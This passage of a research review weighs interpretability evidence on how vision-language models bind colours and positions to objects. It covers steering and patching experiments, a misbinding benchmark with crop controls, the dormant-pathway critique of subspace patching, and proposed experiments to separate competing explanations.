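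It is also unclear how the edit helps. As the formula is written, every image token receives the same vector, so the difference between a left-hand token and a right-hand token stays the same. Later layers rescale and combine the tokens in non-linear ways, which might make the places easier to tell apart, but the vector might also change how the model tends to answer questions about relations. A more direct way to strengthen the signal would be to stretch the part of each token that already lies along u:

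xₜ ← xₜ + α(u · xₜ)u

Two other results suggest that a change in the model's answering tendencies could be part of the explanation. Cui and colleagues applied the probe for left and right to errors about above and below, treating left as above. The probe identified vertical position only 60% of the time, yet adding its vectors corrected 33% of the errors, compared with 35% for a probe trained on vertical position. They suggest that both axes share a code for "first" and "second". But if the correction depended on accurate information about vertical position, we would expect a larger gap between the two probes' correction rates.

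The other result comes from 161 original What'sUp photographs in which one object is on or under another. Gemma-3-4B failed on 55 of them, and in 53 of these the object was on top. The edit corrected 53% of the failures. The test can't show whether the vector improved the model's representation of the scene or only made it more likely to answer "above", which would also correct the errors where the object was on top.

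In a training experiment, Chodavarapu also found that learning transferred between the horizontal and vertical axes. Fine-tuning LLaVA-NeXT-7B only on questions whose answer was left or right raised its accuracy on above and below from 65% to 79% on a separate benchmark. This was about two-thirds of the gain from training on all the spatial questions. The models improved much less on true-or-false statements than on multiple-choice questions, so part of what they learned was how to handle a question format. Chodavarapu trained and tested on photographs, so the experiment doesn't show whether learning from drawn shapes would transfer to photographs.

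### Crowded groups of similar objects

None of the COCO tests by Assouel or Cui and their colleagues asks which colour belongs to which object. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *InstaBind-Lite*, built a benchmark for this question. It has 524 images, mostly from COCO and the web, each with at least one group of three to six objects of the same kind, such as cars, cups or people. The researchers recorded each object's place in the row and its colour, or the colour of the upper clothing for people. There are 9,580 questions of four types:

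- "What color is the leftmost car?"
- "Where is the red car?"
- "What color is the car to the right of the red car?"
- "Is the middle car red?"

Suppose a red, a white and a blue car stand in a row from left to right, and a model is asked for the colour of the leftmost one. Xu and colleagues count the answers "white" and "blue" as *misbinding*, because those colours belong to other cars in the group, and "green" as an error from outside the group. The misbinding rate is the number of misbinding errors divided by the total number of questions, including those answered correctly.

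| Model | Correct | Misbinding | Answer from outside the group | Share of misbindings from an adjacent object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54% | 34% | 8% | 79% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 71% | 19% | 7% | 81% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 72% | 19% | 7% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76% | 14% | 7% | 83% |
| InternVL3-8B | 77% | 14% | 7% | 85% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 80% | 6% | 10% | 78% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 82% | 9% | 8% | 85% |

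In every model except Gemini-3.5-Flash, misbinding was more common than answers from outside the group. Xu and colleagues emphasise that about 80% of the misbindings came from an adjacent object, which they take as evidence of competition between neighbours. But most groups have only three objects, so many misbindings would come from a neighbour by chance. In a group of n, another object picked at random is adjacent with probability 2/n, which gives about 60% for the benchmark's mix of group sizes. The observed 77% to 85% is above this chance rate, but by less than it first appears.

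The questions may explain part of the remaining difference. When a question asks for the colour of the car to the right of the red car, the red car is always next to the correct one, so a model that just repeats "red" from the question makes an adjacent misbinding. About a quarter of the questions are of this type, and separate results for each type would show how much they contribute to the difference.

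If the excess is real, a blurred position signal, like the one Gur-Arieh and colleagues found for long text lists, could explain it. If the position IDs of neighbouring cars overlap in the same way, a model would sometimes select the car next to the right one. But image tokens that contain parts of two cars could produce the same errors, and Xu and colleagues did not examine the models' activations.

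### How much of the misbinding is really binding

Xu and colleagues also showed the models a crop around the correct object, with a 15% margin on each side, and asked directly for its colour. They did this for the 4,261 questions that identify an object by its position or its relation to a neighbour and ask for its colour. With the other objects mostly out of view, the models hardly need to bind anything, so their misbinding rates should fall.

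| Model | Accuracy, whole image | Accuracy, crop | Misbinding, whole image | Misbinding, crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 47.9% | 68.1% | 34.3% | 15.2% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 62.2% | 71.4% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 64.0% | 69.6% | 20.6% | 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.6% | 69.4% | 14.6% | 12.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.9% | 66.7% | 13.6% | 13.4% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 71.5% | 71.5% | 7.2% | 9.0% |
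| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 74.2% | 71.8% | 8.9% | 10.0% |

The misbinding rate fell by about half in LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniCPM-V-2.6, which is good evidence that the other objects had caused many of their errors. In the last four models, it hardly changed or rose. No model scored above 72% on the crops, so every model got more than a quarter of its answers wrong even when it only had to name the colour of the cropped object.

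This suggests that many of the errors come from naming colours. If a model labels a silver car grey and another car in the group happens to be grey, the benchmark counts a misbinding, even though the model located the right car. The crops can also contain fragments of neighbouring objects, and removing the surroundings may cause new errors that replace the old ones. But unless these effects are large, much of what the benchmark counts as misbinding in the stronger models has a cause other than binding.

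Chodavarapu's colour questions offer some evidence that the models really confuse objects. The wrong options were usually the colour of another object in the photograph and an unrelated colour. With one version of the prompt, 62% to 77% of the models' errors were the other object's colour, compared with 50% if they had no preference. The preference disappeared when a grey image replaced the photograph. But the numbers are small, and only LLaVA-NeXT-7B's preference was statistically significant.

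The benchmark is also less cluttered than many photographs because Xu and colleagues removed images with severe occlusion, strong reflections, tiny objects or uncertain colours. Its results therefore apply to crowded but clearly visible objects. Asking models to list the objects and their colours from left to right before answering reduced InternVL3-8B's misbinding rate from 14.0% to 9.7%, but the same prompt reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 54% to 32%.

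### Predicting which photographs a model gets wrong

In Cui and colleagues' results, models that do well on rows of squares don't necessarily do well on COCO photographs. This suggests that controlled scenes don't reliably predict errors on photographs.

| Model | Rows and columns of squares | COCO-spatial |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 100% | 96% |
| Pixtral-12B | 55% | 90% |
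| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100% | 60% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 98% | 53% |

Qwen2-VL-2B and Gemma-3-4B were nearly perfect on squares but the weakest on photographs, while Pixtral-12B did much better on photographs than on squares. The question format explains part of this, because the models had to complete a sentence about the squares but chose between two options for the photographs. On the What'sUp composites, Pixtral-12B scored 44% when it had to complete a sentence and 97% when it chose between two objects. This gap also casts doubt on Cui and colleagues' suggestion that Pixtral-12B did poorly on squares because its language model has to work out the order by itself.

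Comparing models can't show which photographs a given model will get wrong. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, came closer by relating errors to a model's internal vectors for concepts such as colours. They could make a model perceive a red flower as blue by editing these vectors, in naturalistic as well as simplified tasks. The overlap between vectors also correlated strongly with specific error patterns. This could help predict which concepts a model confuses, but predicting which photographs it gets wrong would require a measurement for each photograph. The flower edit also changes a colour rather than the link between a colour and an object.

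Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, used a probe to look for evidence of an object and its correct attribute, such as its colour, material or shape, across the layers of two VLMs. Using over 6,000 images, they estimated that LLaVA-1.6-7B had encoded the evidence for the correct answer in 84% of its errors, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 70%. Allowing for mistakes by the probe, they put the lower bounds at 77.5% and 61%.

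On these estimates, missing visual information explains only a minority of the errors, so detecting the right colour somewhere in the model would be a poor predictor of whether it will answer correctly. Some of the errors may still be binding errors, because a probe can find evidence of both the car and the colour red in a model that has not encoded the link between them. Hasani and colleagues' gains on COCO from added lines and symbols don't establish whether binding was the problem, because they did not compare the errors with internal measurements.

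*InstaBind-Lite* would be good for testing whether the position signal predicts binding errors, since it records every object's position and colour. For each question, researchers could measure whether the last token's activations, before the model retrieves a colour, match the position of the correct object or a neighbour. They should exclude objects whose colour the model misnames even in a crop, and compare photographs with similar numbers and sizes of objects. If position errors cause misbinding, the model should give the neighbour's colour mostly when its activations match the neighbour's position.

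## Do the interventions find the same mechanism?

Using position signals to predict models' errors on photographs makes sense only if the experiments have identified a real mechanism. The experiments used different tasks, models and edits, so their findings could differ even where their conclusions are similar. The table compares the main interventions.

| Task and study | Models | Place of the edit | What moved | Control | Result |
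|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and capitals in text (Feng and Steinhardt) | LLaMA-30b | Names or countries | Mean-difference vector | Random vectors | Accuracy fell from 99–100% to 0–3% |
| Shapes task (Saravanan and colleagues) | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Object tokens and a three-token margin | Mean-difference vector | Random vectors | Original letter in 0–5% of cases |
| Caption completion (Assouel and colleagues) | Seven VLMs | Output of one attention head | Output from an image with the objects swapped | Images that differ only in colour | Three groups of heads |
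| Colour of a named shape (Assouel and colleagues) | Qwen2-VL-7B, later six VLMs | Keys of object tokens in later layers | Average difference between keys | Edits to earlier layers | Other object's colour in 93–99% of cases in Qwen2-VL-7B |
| Neighbour in a row (Cui and colleagues) | Five VLMs | Last token | Whole vector | None | Place first, then colour |
| Neighbour in a row (Cui and colleagues) | Five VLMs | Object tokens | Whole tokens | Strips of tokens | No reliable change |
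| Neighbour in a row (Cui and colleagues) | Five VLMs | Objects and their background strips | Whole tokens | Object tokens alone | Answer switched, with exceptions for columns |
| Left or right in photographs (Kang and colleagues) | 11 VLMs | Words for the objects | Enlarged spatial ID | Random vectors | Just under 65% reversed, against 29.5% |
| Coloured shapes and items in text (Buzeta and colleagues) | Small transformers | Last token | Whole vector | None | Position before image training, content after it |

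### Four kinds of agreement

The experiments agree most closely on the order of the stages. In Qwen2-VL-7B, both Assouel and colleagues and Cui and colleagues found that the last token carries a place a few layers before it carries the colour. But any model that uses a place to look up a colour must have the place first. The shared order is therefore evidence that the models retrieve colours through places, but it gives little evidence about whether they use similar components.

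The relative strength of the stages differs between models. Assouel and colleagues found that the highest causal mediation scores for single heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B were about 0.2 for retrieving an ID and 0.5 for selecting one. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the highest scores were about 0.4 and 0.25. Models may differ in how many heads they use for each step.

The studies agree less about the kind of index. All the IDs except Hasani and colleagues' grounding IDs are meant to be independent of an object's content, but that doesn't settle what they represent. In the Qwen models, Assouel and colleagues found that the last token encodes mostly relative positions, whereas Cui and colleagues found both relative and absolute positions in the vision encoder's output. Kang and colleagues estimated their IDs from fixed cells of a grid, and in the Shapes task the objects never moved, so neither experiment distinguishes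 relative from absolute position.

Assouel and colleagues argue that parsing a scene requires a different circuit from the one text-only models use for abstract patterns, although both work with symbol-like variables. So they also don't claim to have found the text mechanism in images. If they are right, "binding ID" names a function that different circuits can perform.

The studies disagree about which image tokens hold the index. Assouel and colleagues conclude that position IDs are local to the keys of the patches an object covers, but Cui and colleagues conclude that those patches alone don't contain enough ordering information to determine the answer.

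A vector that works across tasks would be more specific evidence of a shared mechanism than a similar order of stages. There is some evidence of such transfer within single models. IDs from caption completion helped models answer spatial questions, and Kang and colleagues' IDs from rendered objects worked on photographs. In Qwen2-VL-2B, position vectors that Cui and colleagues trained on What'sUp corrected 48% of the left-right errors on COCO, compared with 47% for vectors trained on COCO. The COCO vectors corrected 32% of the What'sUp errors, compared with 43% for the What'sUp vectors.

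A vector from one model can't be used directly in another, because the models' activations have different coordinates and often different lengths. Researchers could first learn a linear map between the two models' activations using unrelated images, then test whether a translated ID still moves the answer to the right object. A simpler test would compare studies that used the same model. Saravanan et al. and Assouel et al. both used LLaVA-OneVision-7B. If they found the same index, the binding vector from the Shapes task should also redirect caption completion.

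### Object tokens or background strips

Both conflicting results come from Qwen2-VL-7B. Editing the keys of the object tokens redirected the answer almost every time, but replacing the tokens themselves redirected it reliably only when the background strip moved too.

The conflict may be smaller than it sounds, because the object-only swap, though unreliable, probably changes some answers. Cui and colleagues describe its effect on squares in this model as weak. When they increased the sample from 50 to 100 pairs, their estimates of its peak effect shifted by up to 0.19 on a probability scale, compared with at most 0.04 for the strip swap. If the object swap had done nothing to any pair, the two samples would have given almost the same result.

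Cui and colleagues still had to include the strips when they repeated the swaps in Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemma-3-4B with 15 realistic backgrounds, so the plain background isn't the explanation either. In Gemma, a strip is exactly as wide as an object, so when the objects are in a row, the extra tokens all lie above and below the row.

Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict.

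Assouel and colleagues asked for the colour of a named shape, so a full replacement of the object tokens could move the IDs without changing the answer. Suppose the square is on the left, but its tokens now represent "right". The model finds the square by its shape, picks up "right", searches for "right" and finds the square again. Editing only the later keys prevents this, because the text tokens have already picked up "left", which no longer matches the square.

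Cui and colleagues' question has no such loop, since "left" is given in its wording. Swapping the object tokens should therefore have worked if only those tokens mattered. The question could still make a difference in another way, because the word "left" might produce a query that matches a whole region, while a position taken from an object's own tokens might match that object more narrowly.

The key edit adds a vector to the keys and leaves the values alone. Replacing a token also brings in the new token's values and anything it has absorbed from the other image, such as which colours are nearby. Replacement can fail, but it worked after Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's ordering signal from both the objects and the background, which suggests that the intact background normally competes with the objects.

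In the conference version, Assouel and colleagues doubled the key edit. Suppose a query matches the correct place with a score of 3 and other places with 0. A normal edit, which is a true exchange, gives the edited object a score of 3, while a doubled edit gives it 2 × 3 − 0 = 6. If the object's 4 tokens share attention with a strip's 44 background tokens, which also score 3, the object gets 8% of that attention after a normal edit and 65% after a doubled one. Doubling could therefore overcome a background that a normal edit could not. However, the first version's edit worked without doubling, so the strength of the edit can't explain the result in Qwen2-VL-7B.

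The key edit covered all the later layers, whereas Cui and colleagues replaced the residual stream at one layer at a time. A change at one layer carries forward, but later layers can add to it and may restore the original place from the surrounding tokens. Cui and colleagues succeeded at single layers after removing the encoder's signal, which shows that changing one layer can be enough when the background doesn't conflict with the change.

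The timing of the edits relative to position encoding is an unlikely explanation, because both experiments intervene before the language model applies its rotary embeddings. Assouel and colleagues edited the keys before they were rotated. Replacing the residual stream also happens before rotation, and the new tokens then receive the rotation for their new location.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

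Researchers could run both edits on the same images in Qwen2-VL-7B. Each image would show a row of four shapes in different colours. One question would identify an object by shape ("What colour is the star?") and the other by position ("What colour is the object furthest to the left?"). For each question, they would edit the object tokens, the background of their strips, or both. They would compare adding a vector with full replacement, and editing at one layer with repeating the same edit at every later layer.

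| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The question matters | The same key edit works for the shape question but not for the place question |
| Replacement brings in other information | On the place question, an added vector works where a replacement at the same layers fails |
| The edit has to be strong | A doubled vector works and a single one fails |
| Later layers restore the place | Replacing the tokens once fails, but replacing them at every later layer works |
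| The background competes | The object edit works only after the background's position signal has gone |
| Position encoding matters | Editing keys before and after rotation gives different results |

Editing only the background would show whether the background can change answers by itself or matters only because leaving it unedited creates a contradiction. A control should replace the same number of background tokens elsewhere in the image.

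### What a successful edit does not prove

An edit can produce the predicted answer by pushing the model outside its normal range. Cui and colleagues checked for this by measuring accuracy on seven sets of questions unrelated to spatial relations when they added position vectors to photographs. Accuracy fell by up to 5 percentage points at a strength of 6, and Qwen2-VL-2B lost 16 points on one set at a strength of 13. A strength of 3 kept every loss within 2 points and retained about three-quarters of the benefit, so results at that strength are better evidence of how the model normally works. The same check would be useful for Kang and colleagues' enlarged spatial IDs.

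Choosing settings on the test data is another problem. With the best strength for each photograph and only the errors retested, Gemma-3-4B's accuracy appeared to rise from 53% to 72%. When Cui and colleagues fixed the strength at 6 and retested everything, it rose only from 52.7% to 53.6%, because the edit corrected about 47 answers but made about 43 correct ones wrong. Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy rose more, from 60% to 71%, so the size of this problem depends on the model. Assouel and colleagues also reported the best of many settings in their experiment with rendered animals.

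Keeping only the questions that the model answers correctly can also exaggerate the role of one mechanism. Suppose a model uses place on 70% of questions and gets 95% of those right, and uses content on the other 30% and gets half of those right. It would then have used place on 82% of the questions that remain. After Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's signal, some models had no usable pairs for certain directions.

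A mean-difference vector can also combine an abstract index with a place. In the Shapes task, if the first object is always on the left, the vector contains both differences:

Δ = B + P,

where B is the difference between the two indices and P the difference between right and left. If the index follows the order of mention, researchers could reverse the layout, so that the text mentions the right-hand object first. The vector would then be

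Δ′ = B − P.

Half of Δ + Δ′ is B, and half of Δ − Δ′ is P. Adding B and P separately would show which one swaps the letters. This method assumes that index and place combine by addition, as the binding ID hypothesis assumes for index and content.

If editing an activation doesn't change the output, the model may still use that activation, because a backup mechanism can compensate for the edit. Researchers can check for a backup by editing several heads or sets of tokens together, or by removing one source of information before testing another.

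### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, raised a more basic objection to subspace patching, a form of activation patching that copies only the part of an activation that lies along chosen directions. They argued that subspace patching can change the output by activating a normally dormant pathway, so the edit may work even if the model doesn't use those directions to represent the property in question.

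A network with a two-dimensional activation is enough to show this. It receives a number x and computes

h = (h₁, h₂) = (x, 0), y = x + 2h₂.

The output y always equals x because a direct connection carries x to y. The first coordinate, h₁, also encodes x, but nothing downstream uses h₁. The second coordinate could change the output, but it is always zero.

Now run the network on x = −1 and patch in activations from a run on x = 1. Replacing the whole of h changes (−1, 0) to (1, 0), and the output stays at −1. That is the right conclusion, since h plays no part in the answer. But suppose the researcher copies only the part along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2:

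h ← h + [v · (h′ − h)]v = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The output is now −1 + 2 × 1 = 1, the same as the network would give for the other input. The patch used the difference in the unused coordinate to switch on the dormant one. Makelov and colleagues also found this effect in language models, both when identifying a person in a sentence and when recalling facts. They described a case where subspace patching worked as intended, and called for further evidence that a patched subspace is the one the model uses.

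Wu and colleagues (2024) disputed this in a published reply. They argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers explanations that most researchers would find intuitive and desirable. They attributed the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces. The dispute is partly about what counts as a faithful explanation. Both sides can accept the arithmetic of the small example and still disagree about how often real models behave like it.

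The conflict over object tokens is similar in that a partial edit works where a full replacement does not, but most binding edits use mean differences, which are less vulnerable to the same problem. A direction that is always zero in normal runs can't contribute to an average of those runs. In the small network, the mean difference between runs on 1 and −1 is (2, 0), so adding it changes only the unused coordinate and leaves the output alone. This protection is weaker for enlarged edits, which may push later, non-linear steps outside their usual range.

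The position vectors that Cui and colleagues added to photographs are more likely to activate dormant pathways, because they are the weights of a probe. Training changes a probe's weight for a coordinate only if that coordinate varies in the data. Otherwise the weight stays close to its starting value, which is usually random, so adding the vector could activate a dormant pathway. Random vectors would tend to do this too, but they corrected far fewer errors in most tests, so dormant pathways probably don't explain most of the benefit.

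### The same task in images and text

Some of the evidence about binding in VLMs comes from text, including Buzeta and colleagues' tests on released Qwen models. Whether it applies to images depends on how much VLMs use the same mechanisms for both. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Same Task, Different Circuits* by giving VLMs equivalent tasks in images and text, such as counting objects in an image and counting words in a text. For each version of a task, they identified a circuit, the set of components that the model relies on to do it.

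The circuits for images and text were largely separate but performed similar functions. Most of the difference was in how the models processed the image or text itself, not the question and answer. Image representations came to resemble text representations only in later layers, too late to affect the processing of later tokens much. Copying image representations from later layers back into earlier ones closed about a third of the accuracy gap between images and text, on average.

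A VLM could therefore use an index for both text and images without using the same attention heads. Researchers could test this for binding by showing coloured shapes in an image, describing the same shapes in words, and ranking the heads for each version. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 784 heads, so two unrelated sets of 50 heads would share about three by chance. A large overlap would suggest shared components. Swapping the heads' outputs between the two versions would then test whether those components also encode binding in the same way.

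### Testing the methods on known mechanisms

Nobody knows the correct mechanism in a released VLM in advance, so researchers can only compare methods with each other. A network with a known mechanism would let them check whether a method gives the right answer.

One way to get a network with a known mechanism is to build it. *Tracr* (Lindner and colleagues, 2023) compiles short programs into transformer weights, so the program specifies what each part does. Another way is to train a network towards a chosen mechanism. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* by rewarding a network when interchange interventions on selected activations had the effects that a given causal model predicted.

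The small transformers that Buzeta and colleagues trained don't meet this standard. The researchers knew the training task, but they inferred the mechanism afterwards with interventions and probes, the methods that need checking. These methods can also support different conclusions. At the word for an object, the object's attribute was harder to decode with probes in the Qwen language models than in the matching VLMs. The researchers took this to confirm that the language models rely on position, but their interventions on the same language models favoured content over position.

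For binding, researchers could build several networks that answer the same questions about coloured shapes in different ways:

- One would hold each object's place only in that object's tokens.
- One would spread the place across the background strip.
- One would match colours and shapes directly, without an index.
- One would use the object tokens but have a second route that takes over when they fail.

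Each network could also contain unused place information, which a probe should detect but which shouldn't affect the results of an intervention. Running the key edit, the object swap and the strip swap on all four networks would show the pattern of results each mechanism produces. If the strip swap succeeded on both of the first two, for example, its success in a VLM couldn't establish that the background matters. The object swap would then have to distinguish the two mechanisms.

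Built networks are much simpler than trained ones, whose activations often mix many features in the same directions. An intervention that identifies the right mechanism in all four built networks could therefore still fail in a VLM. Researchers would need a good reason to trust an intervention in a larger model if it identifies the wrong mechanism in a network this simple.
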